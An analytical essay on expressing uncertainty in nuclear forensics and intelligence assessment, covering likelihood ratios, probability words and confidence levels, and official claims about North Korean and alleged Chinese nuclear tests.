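Suppose that a pattern of impurities occurs in 80 percent of the samples from one plant and in 2 percent of the samples from all other plants. (All figures in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 40, which counts as moderate support on the scale. If investigators put the odds that a seized sample came from this plant at 1 to 20 before the analysis, the result multiplies those odds by 40, to 2 to 1, and raises the probability from about 5 percent to 67 percent. If the odds had started at 1 to 1,000, they would now be 1 to 25, and the plant would still be an unlikely source. The laboratory would write "moderate support" in both cases, because it reports on the impurities and leaves the starting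 odds to the investigators.

Under the ITWG's grades, a laboratory might report the sample and the plant's material as "conclusive similar". That grade would be correct even if half the plants in the world produced the same pattern. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the laboratory must find out how common the pattern is elsewhere, which is often difficult in nuclear forensics.

The 2 percent figure has to come from a reference set. If the set contains 50 samples from other plants and one of them shows the pattern, the observed rate is 2 percent, but a 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05 percent to 11 percent. At the upper end, the likelihood ratio is about 7.5, which counts as weak support, and the probability that the sample came from the plant drops from 67 percent to 27 percent.

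More samples from the same plants would narrow the interval, but they would not help if the set lacked an important plant. Suppose a second plant, missing from the set, uses the same process and shows the pattern just as often, and that each of the two plants had a 1 in 21 probability of being the source before the analysis. After the analysis, each has a probability of about 40 percent, and all the other plants together have about 20 percent. The correct likelihood ratio for the first plant against all the others, including the second, is about 14. This is still "moderate support", so the wording of the report would not change even though the first plant has gone from the probable source to one of two equally likely sources.

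An analyst combining evidence may multiply two likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the source is known. Kristo and colleagues left some measurements out of their statistical comparison for a similar reason. They also suspected that several of the trace elements they kept were linked, because steel equipment can leave iron and other metals behind together. Multiplying a separate ratio for each metal would count the same contamination several times.

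Whether a numerical scale is better than a set of grades depends on the laboratory's reference set. With a large set, a likelihood ratio gives investigators much more information than the grade "similar". But if the laboratory has only a dozen samples from three countries, a ratio of 40 looks more exact than it is, and the laboratory would do better to give a range or say that it does not know how common the pattern is.

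### Are inconclusive results errors?

The ITWG exercises could in principle show how often graded findings are wrong, because the organisers know where the samples came from. But according to *Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG) Exercise Task Group*, a paper on the series, individual laboratories' results are confidential and the group aims to publish only a summary. This protects laboratories that try something new and fail, but it also means that a court or a minister has no error rate for the laboratory that handled the case.

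Even with the data, people would disagree about how to count inconclusive results, as firearms examiners have for years. In a 2014 study by Baldwin and colleagues, 218 examiners judged whether cartridge cases came from the same gun. In 2,178 comparisons, the cartridge cases came from different guns. The examiners correctly said so 1,421 times, wrongly declared a match 22 times, and called the other 735 inconclusive.

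| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive results | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted, but not as errors | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake if the evidence was good enough for a definite one. A low error rate may then mean only that examiners avoided the difficult comparisons. They proposed that researchers establish which test items really are inconclusive and mark the answers accordingly. Alex Biedermann and Kyriakos Kotsoglou replied in 2021 that an inconclusive "error" is a contradiction in terms, because two cartridge cases either came from the same gun or did not, and an examiner who declines to choose has not said anything false.

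Biedermann and Kotsoglou are right about the logic, but Dror and Scurich have identified a problem for anyone who uses the results. A laboratory that always answered "inconclusive" would never accuse the wrong plant, but it would be useless. In a 2024 article, Swofford and colleagues suggested a reasonable solution. They call an inconclusive result appropriate if the analyst followed the method and inappropriate if not, and they separately judge how well the method can distinguish two sources. The simplest remedy is to publish all the counts, as in the firearms study, so readers can calculate the rate they need.

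The nuclear exercises include an example of each kind. In 2017, "inconclusive" was the appropriate result for the bulk isotopes because the two pellets had the same average composition. In 2010, the unweighted tally was inconclusive because it mixed two questions, one of which could already be answered clearly from the isotopes.

Exclusions raise a similar problem, which has been debated much less. According to *The Overlooked Risks of Non-Validated Exclusions* (2024), forensic laboratories have become more careful about false identifications, but two influential US reviews of forensic science, from 2009 and 2016, were more lenient about exclusions. Nuclear analysts rely heavily on exclusion, which can fail for ordinary reasons. If a laboratory had received only one particle from pellet B, it would probably have measured 0.3 or 4.5 percent uranium-235, compared that with the manufacturing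 plant's records of pellets at 1 percent, and wrongly excluded the plant.

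## Probability words and confidence levels in intelligence reports

When an intelligence agency uses a laboratory's result, it has to tell its readers how probable a claim is and how solid the basis for that judgement is. US and British analysts express probability with words such as "likely", and use a separate scale of low, moderate or high confidence for the strength of the evidence and reasoning. Readers often confuse the two scales, and the agencies sometimes have too.

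### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a national intelligence estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint report, on the danger of an invasion of Yugoslavia. They wrote that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for such estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered with his personal view, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planning staff had assumed much lower odds.

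Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20. He found this more disturbing than the confusion at the State Department, because the board had worked over the sentence and approved it without agreeing on what it meant.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to attach numbers to eleven common phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify. For their second chart, they started from the numbers and used only five grades between impossibility and certainty. "Probable" meant about 75 percent, give or take 12, and "almost certain" about 93 percent, give or take 6. They reserved "possible" for events to which analysts could not assign odds, and they banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

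Some of Kent's colleagues thought that such definitions gave language a false precision. He called them "poets", but admitted that they had one good argument, which was that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. He also noticed that an analyst who followed his chart would call something important with a 30 percent chance "improbable", which sounds more dismissive than the analyst intends. Giving the number avoids this problem, which also arises with a flag from the imaginary test for undeclared training compute. The flag makes the claim more than 13 times as probable, but at 27 percent the claim is still "unlikely" on Kent's chart and on both of the official scales below.

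Kent's chart never became standard. In the words of the CIA's introduction to his essay, his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail". In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA history. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, the US intelligence agencies' own college, describes a second scale in this experiment, in which analysts used letters to show their confidence in the source material. The agency later discontinued the pilot.

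### Directive 203 and the Probability Yardstick

The current US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Later technical amendments cover matters such as annual training. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

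| US words | US range | UK words | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
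| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The US and British scales can give the same estimate quite different names. An American analyst who puts a claim at 42 percent should call it "unlikely", while a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility", a phrase that Kent's ban on adjectives would have excluded. The British ranges, unlike the US ones, have gaps between them. These gaps may discourage arguments over whether a claim is at 19 or 21 percent, but they also leave no term for exactly even odds.

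Even a reader who knows the table learns only a range from a probability word. In the US system, "likely" covers both 56 and 79 percent, which could justify very different decisions. The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. An analyst could answer this objection by giving a range narrower than the official one, for example "likely (60 to 70 percent)".

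Analysts also use the official US words less often than the directive suggests. In The Cipher Brief, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and called it restrictive and cumbersome. The 2009 US statement that North Korea had "probably" conducted a nuclear test came more than five years before the present directive, so readers cannot assume that "probably" has the meaning given in this table.

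### What a confidence level measures

Under Directive 203, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. The directive does not define the three levels. The most widely quoted definitions come from a 2007 estimate on Iran, which Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, reprints in part:

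- **High:** The information is of high quality, or the nature of the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement may still be wrong.
- **Moderate:** The information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but its quality or corroboration falls short of what high confidence requires.
- **Low:** The information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

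British analysts consider the information, the rigour of their own analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then add a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence.

Suppose that someone has stolen a sealed container from a nuclear store. Two agencies might report as follows (the case is invented):

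- It is likely that the container holds highly enriched uranium. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one informant whose access we could not check.
- It is unlikely that the container holds highly enriched uranium. We have high confidence in this judgement, because complete records show such uranium in only three of the ten containers, and the thief could not tell them apart.

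The second agency has very good grounds for its estimate of 30 percent. It has not ruled the uranium out, although an official who remembers only the words "high confidence" might think it has. The first agency thinks the uranium is more likely than not, but one discovery about the informant could change its mind.

Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". The 2007 estimate had combined the two when the agencies assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some fissile material usable in a weapon. One reader might think that "low confidence" reduces "probably" to less than even odds, while another might treat the two expressions as a muddled way of saying the same thing. Kent had noticed a similar problem with phrases such as "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each meant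 75 percent, a reader who multiplied them would get about 56 percent, which no analyst had intended.

Complaints from senior readers led to the rule. The National Intelligence University reports that in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to state probability and confidence separately in the President's Daily Brief and in papers from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates. The 2015 directive extended the rule to all the agencies. The judgement on Iran would now need two sentences: "Iran has probably imported some fissile material usable in a weapon. We have low confidence in this judgement." A third sentence giving the reason would help readers more than either of these.

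### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The following April, US intelligence officials told reporters what they thought the building was. The transcript is public as *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The officials had given President Bush four conclusions, each with its own level of confidence.

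| Conclusion | Confidence | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building housed a nuclear reactor | High | Dozens of photographs from the ground, some of the interior, which matched overhead images |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade | High | Repeated visits by North Korean nuclear officials |
| North Koreans helped to build this reactor | Medium at the time of the strike, higher afterwards | A design like the one at Yongbyon; a shipment from North Korea, probably to the site |
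| The reactor was meant to supply a weapons programme | Low | No equipment for producing electricity, and a poor design for research |

The last line puzzled the reporters. The officials said they believed that the reactor was for weapons and could see no other reason for building it. But they had not found a plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel or any work on a weapon. One reporter asked whether they had told the Israelis about their low confidence. An official replied that the levels only separated claims with a large body of evidence from claims without one, and did not mean "more or less sure".

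This reply follows the official distinction, but it goes slightly too far. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an analyst begins with a probability of 95 percent that the reactor was for weapons, and that the agencies had an even chance of finding another part of a weapons programme if one existed. If they search and find nothing, the probability falls to about 90 percent. The missing evidence should therefore have made the officials a little less sure that the reactor was for weapons, as well as less confident in the basis for that judgement.

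The officials never attached a probability word to this conclusion. "We believe it" could mean 60 percent or 99 percent, so the reporters had only the word "low" to work with. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, said the administration was "convinced" that North Korea had assisted Syria's covert nuclear activities and had "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Someone who read only the statement would probably not have guessed that the second claim carried the lowest confidence level.

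The low confidence level had already influenced a decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, quote the memoirs of Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA. Hayden had told Bush that the site was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence. According to Hayden, Bush answered that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, that low confidence made such a threat hard to justify, and that the United States would not strike. Bush could reach this decision without doubting the reactor's purpose, because he needed evidence he could show to others and the confidence level indicated that he had too little.

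### Iran's "nuclear weapons program"

The best-known misreading of an intelligence estimate involved neither probability words nor confidence levels. In November 2007 the US agencies completed an estimate on Iran, and the White House released its key judgements on 3 December. In the opening clause, the agencies judged "with high confidence that in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". The Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude". Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory", and President Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions had faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese.

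A footnote to the opening clause defined "nuclear weapons program" as Iran's work on designing and building a weapon, plus any secret uranium conversion and enrichment, and explicitly excluded Iran's declared civil work on both. Iran had resumed its declared enrichment in January 2006, and the UN Security Council had demanded that it stop. Treverton points out that how soon Iran could get a bomb depended on how fast it accumulated fissile material, and that the key judgements did not explain this. In the same sentence as the opening clause, the agencies assessed with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

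The agencies had high confidence that Iran halted the programme in 2003, but only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme. A reader who applied the footnote's definition strictly would have taken the opening clause as a firmer claim about Iran's secret conversion and enrichment work than the agencies made later, when they wrote that this work had "probably" halted.

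The easily misread clause came first because the agencies' leaders thought it reported the most important change since 2005, when they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. New rules also called for analysts to point out such changes. The leaders had decided against publication and were writing for officials who knew the subject, but Bush reversed that decision within days, partly because he expected a leak. The risk of publication was foreseeable, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) noted that the law requiring the estimate had also asked for an unclassified summary.

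At the Syria briefing, an intelligence official regretted the "unfortunate choice of words" in the Iran estimate. He said that a weapons programme needs fissile material, a missile or other means of delivery, and a warhead design, and that Iran had stopped only the design work. His explanation was clearer than the estimate's wording but narrower than its footnote, which also covered secret enrichment.

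Treverton thinks the agencies should have opened with a prominent warning that the estimate was not about Iran's civil programme. They could have written: "Iran continues to enrich uranium at its declared sites, which could shorten the time it would need to build a bomb. It stopped its work on designing a weapon in autumn 2003." The agencies' main conclusion held up, and senior intelligence officials repeated it into 2012. The trouble came from a phrase whose technical definition was much narrower than its everyday meaning, and a different confidence level would not have prevented it.

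### Do confidence levels mix too many things?

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" combines three questions: how reliable the available evidence is, how far apart reasonable opinions could be, and how much new information could change the estimate. The answers can differ. Climate scientists may use detailed, rigorous models and still reach substantially different results, so reliable evidence can leave a wide range of reasonable opinion. In the stolen container example, the second agency has reliable records and no sensible analyst would stray far from 30 percent, but opening the container would move the probability to 0 or 100 percent. "High confidence" describes the records well, but it could lead an official to conclude wrongly that there is nothing more to learn.

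The question about new information matters most when a leader must choose between acting now and waiting. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that in spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him estimates from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, with most around 80, that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about even.

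Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a range of probabilities always implies a single figure. If 40 and 80 percent are equally plausible, the president should act as if the probability were 60 percent, the average of the two. Suppose one adviser said 95 percent, six said 80, one said 60 and two said 35 (the numbers of advisers are invented). With equal weights, the average is about 70 percent. In an interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman argued that Obama, by settling on even odds, had implicitly given most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. Friedman said analysts should have given Obama one clear likelihood and then separately told him how much confidence people had in it.

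Their 2014 article proposes that a confidence statement should mainly describe how far the estimate could move. If the probability is 60 percent and another month of surveillance would either raise it to 90 percent or lower it to 10, the president has a good reason to wait, provided the delay is not too dangerous. If the month could only move the estimate to 65 or 55 percent, he might as well decide now. The words "moderate confidence" would not distinguish these situations.

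In 2014 Friedman and Zeckhauser thought the amount of information behind an estimate should in itself have little influence on a decision. They gave it more importance in 2018, because governments often need concrete evidence to justify doing harm. The later view seems right. A jury should not convict someone on a stereotype, however certain the jurors feel, and Bush's decision about Syria followed similar reasoning. The 2018 article also reports survey experiments in which both national security professionals and untrained participants could tell the three questions apart.

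The National Intelligence University's paper objects, more basically, that the same factors determine both the probability and the confidence level. It calls it nonsensical to write that a country "almost certainly will invade" its neighbour tomorrow and then report low confidence in this judgement. Invasions are rare, so only strong evidence could make one almost certain. Low confidence would make sense if the analysts had written that the country would almost certainly *not* invade tomorrow, because they could rely on the low base rate of invasions while knowing little about this country. Friedman and Zeckhauser give a similar example of a doctor who, before running any tests, tells a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely.

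The two scales are therefore related but not redundant. The paper's criticisms of how agencies use confidence levels are harder to answer. Agencies disagreed about the criteria for each level, most products seemed to default to "moderate", and years of revised guidance had not shown that the levels accurately conveyed uncertainty. Agencies can check their probabilities against outcomes over many cases, but there is no equally simple test for "moderate confidence". The paper raised the question of whether agencies should reinforce the levels, refine them, replace them or do nothing.

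The British government argues that confidence ratings help readers judge how much weight to put on an assessment and how easily it might change, and that they show where more work would help. The US experience with Iraq supports this. Michael Morell, a former senior CIA official whom Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, thought the analysts' biggest mistake was never rigorously asking themselves how confident they were that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The 2002 estimate on those weapons did contain confidence levels, but according to the National Intelligence University, it did not explain them.

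## Official statements on suspected nuclear tests in North Korea and China

Many public statements about suspected nuclear tests are only two or three sentences long and give no confidence level, so readers have to judge the strength of the evidence from a word or two. Since 2006, US officials have announced that debris "confirms" a North Korean test, that North Korea "probably" conducted two more, and that the US government "is aware" of Chinese tests. The claim about China was worded as firmly as the 2006 announcement, though it had less public evidence behind it than the others.

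### Seismic waves, xenon and the monitoring network

In an earthquake, the rock on one side of a fault slips past the rock on the other. Compressional waves arrive first, followed by strong shear waves and surface waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so its compressional waves are strong and the others are weak. Dengler (2026), in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, recalls that most students in an introductory earthquake course could tell the two apart in an exam. Depth is another clue, because no one tests bombs tens of miles underground. Small events are much harder to classify, because their waves fade into background noise before they reach most stations.

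Seismologists also use the size of the signal to estimate the yield, which is the energy of the explosion expressed as a weight of TNT. One common formula for explosions in hard rock is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ (yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 5.1 corresponds to about 7 kilotons. If the magnitude is uncertain by 0.2 in either direction, the yield could be from 4 to 14 kilotons. The type of rock and the depth of the explosion add further uncertainty.

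Radioactive xenon can help show whether an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot. Nuclear fission produces several forms of the gas, which does not react with rock and may seep out through cracks. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days and xenon-131m about twelve, so their ratio gives a rough date for the fission. Reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon, but xenon found downwind of a recent explosion is strong evidence of a nuclear test if its age matches the explosion's date. Finding no xenon is only weak evidence against a test, because a well-sealed tunnel may hold the gas in.

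The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects both kinds of evidence. Its International Monitoring System has 307 certified stations and laboratories worldwide. The treaty is not yet in force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said in April 2026 that the network had detected all six North Korean tests, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Xenon from those tests was much harder to detect.

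### North Korea, 2006 to 2013

ODNI announced its findings on North Korea's first three tests in very brief releases, all titled *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (ODNI 2006, 2009, 2013).

| Test | Finding | Yield | Radioactive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Debris "confirms" a nuclear explosion | "less than a kiloton" | Debris in air samples from 11 October |
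| 25 May 2009 | North Korea "probably conducted" a nuclear explosion | "approximately a few kilotons" | None detected |
| 12 February 2013 | "seismic event with explosive characteristics", then "probably conducted" | "approximately several kilotons" | None public until April |

The evidence in 2006 justified the strong verb "confirms". Seismic stations had located an explosion in a remote mountain area, North Korea had announced a nuclear test there, and the debris showed that the explosion was not purely chemical. Two weeks after the test, a CTBTO station at Yellowknife in northern Canada also detected xenon-133.

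In 2009 neither the CTBTO nor anyone else reported such evidence. Pollack (2009), in *Did North Korea Test a Nuke?*, wrote that the word "probably" was raising "all sorts of eyebrows", and gave two reasons for its use. US intelligence analysts routinely use such words because nothing is ever completely certain, and without radioactive traces, the explosion could conceivably have been a very large chemical one. Pollack found a chemical explosion implausible because specialists at a conference in Vienna had discussed the idea and basically dismissed it, and because everyone would have noticed if North Korea had trucked 2,000 tons of TNT up a mountain. On whether North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, he wrote, "I'd bet on it."

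If Pollack was right, "probably" was too weak. Suppose the odds that the explosion was nuclear were 99 to 1 before anyone looked for xenon, and that half of all underground tests release too little xenon to detect (both figures are invented). Finding no xenon would halve the odds to about 50 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. On the present US scale of probability words, that is "almost certain", two grades above "probable". ODNI may have had unpublished reasons for more doubt, but its wording also fits a pattern in which "confirms" meant that the agencies had radioactive evidence and "probably" meant that they did not. If so, a reader who took "probably" as a statement of the odds would have been more doubtful than the analysts. ODNI could have avoided this by writing, "North Korea almost certainly conducted an underground nuclear explosion. We have not detected the radioactive material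 that would confirm it."

In 2013 ODNI issued two notices on the day of the test. The first said only that ODNI was aware of a "seismic event with explosive characteristics" and was evaluating the information. This accurately described what a seismic record alone can show within hours. The second notice added the word "nuclear", qualified by "probably". The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, dated 3 April, noted that there was still no public data on emissions from the test. A few days later, a CTBTO station at Takasaki in Japan detected both forms of xenon, in a ratio that fitted fission more than 50 days earlier. Only about one in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 atoms remained by then, and the station might have found nothing if the gas had escaped a few weeks later.

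The wording of the yields was less careful. "Less than a kiloton" sets an upper limit, but "a few" and "several" do not, and a reader in 2013 could guess only that the third explosion was somewhat larger than the second. The South Korean defence ministry's estimate of 6 to 7 kilotons, which the Congressional Research Service also reported, was too precise. Under the formula above, 6 and 7 kilotons differ by only 0.05 in magnitude, and seismological agencies commonly differ by more than that over a single event. "About 7 kilotons, and probably between 4 and 14" would have been more informative than "several" and would have reflected the uncertainty better than "6 to 7".

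### The hydrogen bomb claims of 2016 and 2017

North Korea said that its fourth test, on 6 January 2016, was of a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and is usually far more powerful than a fission bomb. The White House press secretary, Josh Earnest, replied the same day that the initial analysis was "not consistent" with a successful hydrogen bomb test. The event had about the same magnitude as the 2013 test, which was much too small for a successful hydrogen bomb. Earnest disputed the type of bomb but not that the test was nuclear, and the word "successful" left open the possibility of a hydrogen bomb that had mostly failed. After the fifth test, that September, President Obama condemned "North Korea's September 9 nuclear test" without hedging.

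North Korea claimed a hydrogen bomb again on 3 September 2017. This time the US Geological Survey registered a magnitude of 6.3, according to *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026). The formula gives almost 300 kilotons for this magnitude, and about 160 for a magnitude of 6.1. General John Hyten, who commanded the US nuclear forces, told reporters that, as a military officer, he assumed from the size of the explosion that it was a hydrogen bomb. He was right to say "assume", because size alone cannot prove the design. The United States tested a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons in 1952. But a commander has good reason to prepare for the more dangerous possibility before it is proved.

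Large tests can also make later monitoring harder. Phelan reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 earthquakes near the North Korean site since testing began there. A small tremor at a test site may be a delayed effect of old explosions, so its location is weaker evidence of a new test than it seems.

### The American claim about 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had "conducted one such yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020" (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He used no probability word or confidence level and described no evidence. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and that it had hidden its activities by "decoupling", or setting off an explosion in a large underground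 cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock.

Earlier US reports were more cautious. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) quotes the State Department's August 2019 statement that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* quotes the following year's report, in which activities at China's Lop Nur test site merely "raise concerns".

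The phrase "tests or experiments" avoided a difficult question of definition. Liang says that the countries which negotiated the treaty all understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. But Rodgers and Bermudez write in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the treaty contains no agreed definition, and that the exact line is technically hard to draw. The US interpretation allows detonating chemical explosives around plutonium without starting such a reaction, as nuclear powers regularly do. By calling the 2020 test "yield producing", DiNanno implied that it was banned.

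Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which Yeaw located at Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* also quotes him as calling the data "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". AP's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* reports that six days later he told the Geneva conference it was "a probable explosion". On the official US scale, "probable" means 55 to 80 percent, while "very little possibility" of anything else suggests at least 95 percent.

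Newspapers had already gone further than Yeaw. bne IntelliNews' *US official confident China shook Kazakhstan with underground nuclear weapons test* (2026) summarised his view as "almost certainly" a nuclear test, and The Washington Times (2026) opened its story by stating outright that China had detonated a secret nuclear blast.

Even if the event was certainly an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. Yeaw put the yield at 10 tonnes if the explosion was nuclear or 5 tonnes if it was conventional, according to AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026). In 2009, Pollack could dismiss a chemical explosion because someone would have noticed 2,000 tons of TNT, but five tonnes would fit on one lorry. Yeaw said that the signal was not typical of mining, but this does not exclude an experiment with conventional explosives at a military site. Osugi (2026),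 in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, points out that nobody has announced any radioactive traces. No public evidence therefore supports calling the event a nuclear explosion rather than a conventional one.

The US government may have secret evidence for the allegation. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether he had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. In March the Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests, according to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), by the Polish research institute PISM, noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation.

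It would help to know how the Americans settled on 22 June 2020. If an informant or an intercepted message pointed to that date, and analysts then found a signal resembling an explosion at the right time and place, each piece of evidence would considerably strengthen the other. If analysts instead searched years of recordings for anything that looked like an explosion, they would probably have found something even if China had carried out no tests in those years.

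### What the CTBTO, China and NORSAR replied

The CTBTO responded to DiNanno within hours. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that the network could detect tests with yields equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. For 22 June 2020, he said, the network had found nothing "consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test, and closer analysis had not changed this finding.

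On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, repeated Floyd's finding but left out the 500-tonne figure. He said the finding "fully demonstrates" that the accusation against China was "completely groundless", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). China also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. That was not far-fetched, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, but such a motive would not make the US claim about China false.

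On 17 February, the day Yeaw gave the exact time, Floyd (2026) issued a second statement, saying that the network had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. They were "far below" the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said the CTBTO could not confidently determine their cause from "this data alone".

Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, published its own analysis, which Liang quotes. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which "can be consistent with explosive sources". But small earthquakes can produce similar signals, especially in the records of a single good station. NORSAR also could not locate the event precisely, and concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

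These positions are easier to compare if the explosion and its nuclear nature are separate questions.

| | Was it an explosion? | Was it nuclear? |
|---|---|---|
| DiNanno, 6 February | Yes | Yes |
| Yeaw, 17 February | "Very little possibility" of anything else | Yes |
| Yeaw, 23 February | "Probable" | Yes |
| Floyd, 17 February | Impossible to say with confidence | Impossible to say with confidence |
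| NORSAR, 19 February | Possibly, but perhaps an earthquake | Cannot confirm or refute |
| China | No explanation in the statements above | No |

The CTBTO had an institutional reason for caution as well as a scientific one. Osugi notes that the treaty leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states.

### Why "no event consistent with a test" does not mean "no test"

Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd first reported no suspicious event and then, eleven days later, two events of unknown cause. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) provides a possible explanation. The CTBTO's data centre publishes a bulletin of analyst-reviewed events. For a large area around Lop Nur, the bulletin contains only one event on 22 June, more than an hour after 9:18. Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete for this region only above a magnitude of about 4, so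 it could easily omit an event of magnitude 2.75. Once Yeaw had published the time, CTBTO staff would have known which few seconds of the recordings to examine.

Floyd's wording also changed. On 6 February Floyd said the network was capable of "detecting" explosions above 500 tonnes, and on 17 February that it was capable of "identifying" them. "Identifying" is more accurate, because the network can detect much smaller events. It had recorded two that the Americans put at about 10 tonnes, but it cannot reliably tell an explosion from an earthquake at that size. The phrase "consistent with" was unfortunate for the same reason. An event too small to classify is literally consistent with both an explosion and an earthquake, so the network *had* detected something consistent with a very small test.

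Kitov lists three possible explanations for why the CTBTO reported no test: the event was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or there was no event. Only the last would clear China, and Floyd ruled it out in his second statement, though the event may still have been an earthquake.

A non-detection is stronger evidence against a test when the network is more likely to identify one. As an invented example, suppose an analyst initially puts the probability of a test that day at 20 percent. If the network would identify 95 percent of tests of the alleged size, a non-detection lowers that probability to about 1 percent. If it would identify only 2 percent of them, the probability stays just below 20 percent. Li Song treated the non-detection as if the first case applied. He omitted the 500-tonne figure, which shows that the second case is much closer to the truth for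 a 10-tonne test.

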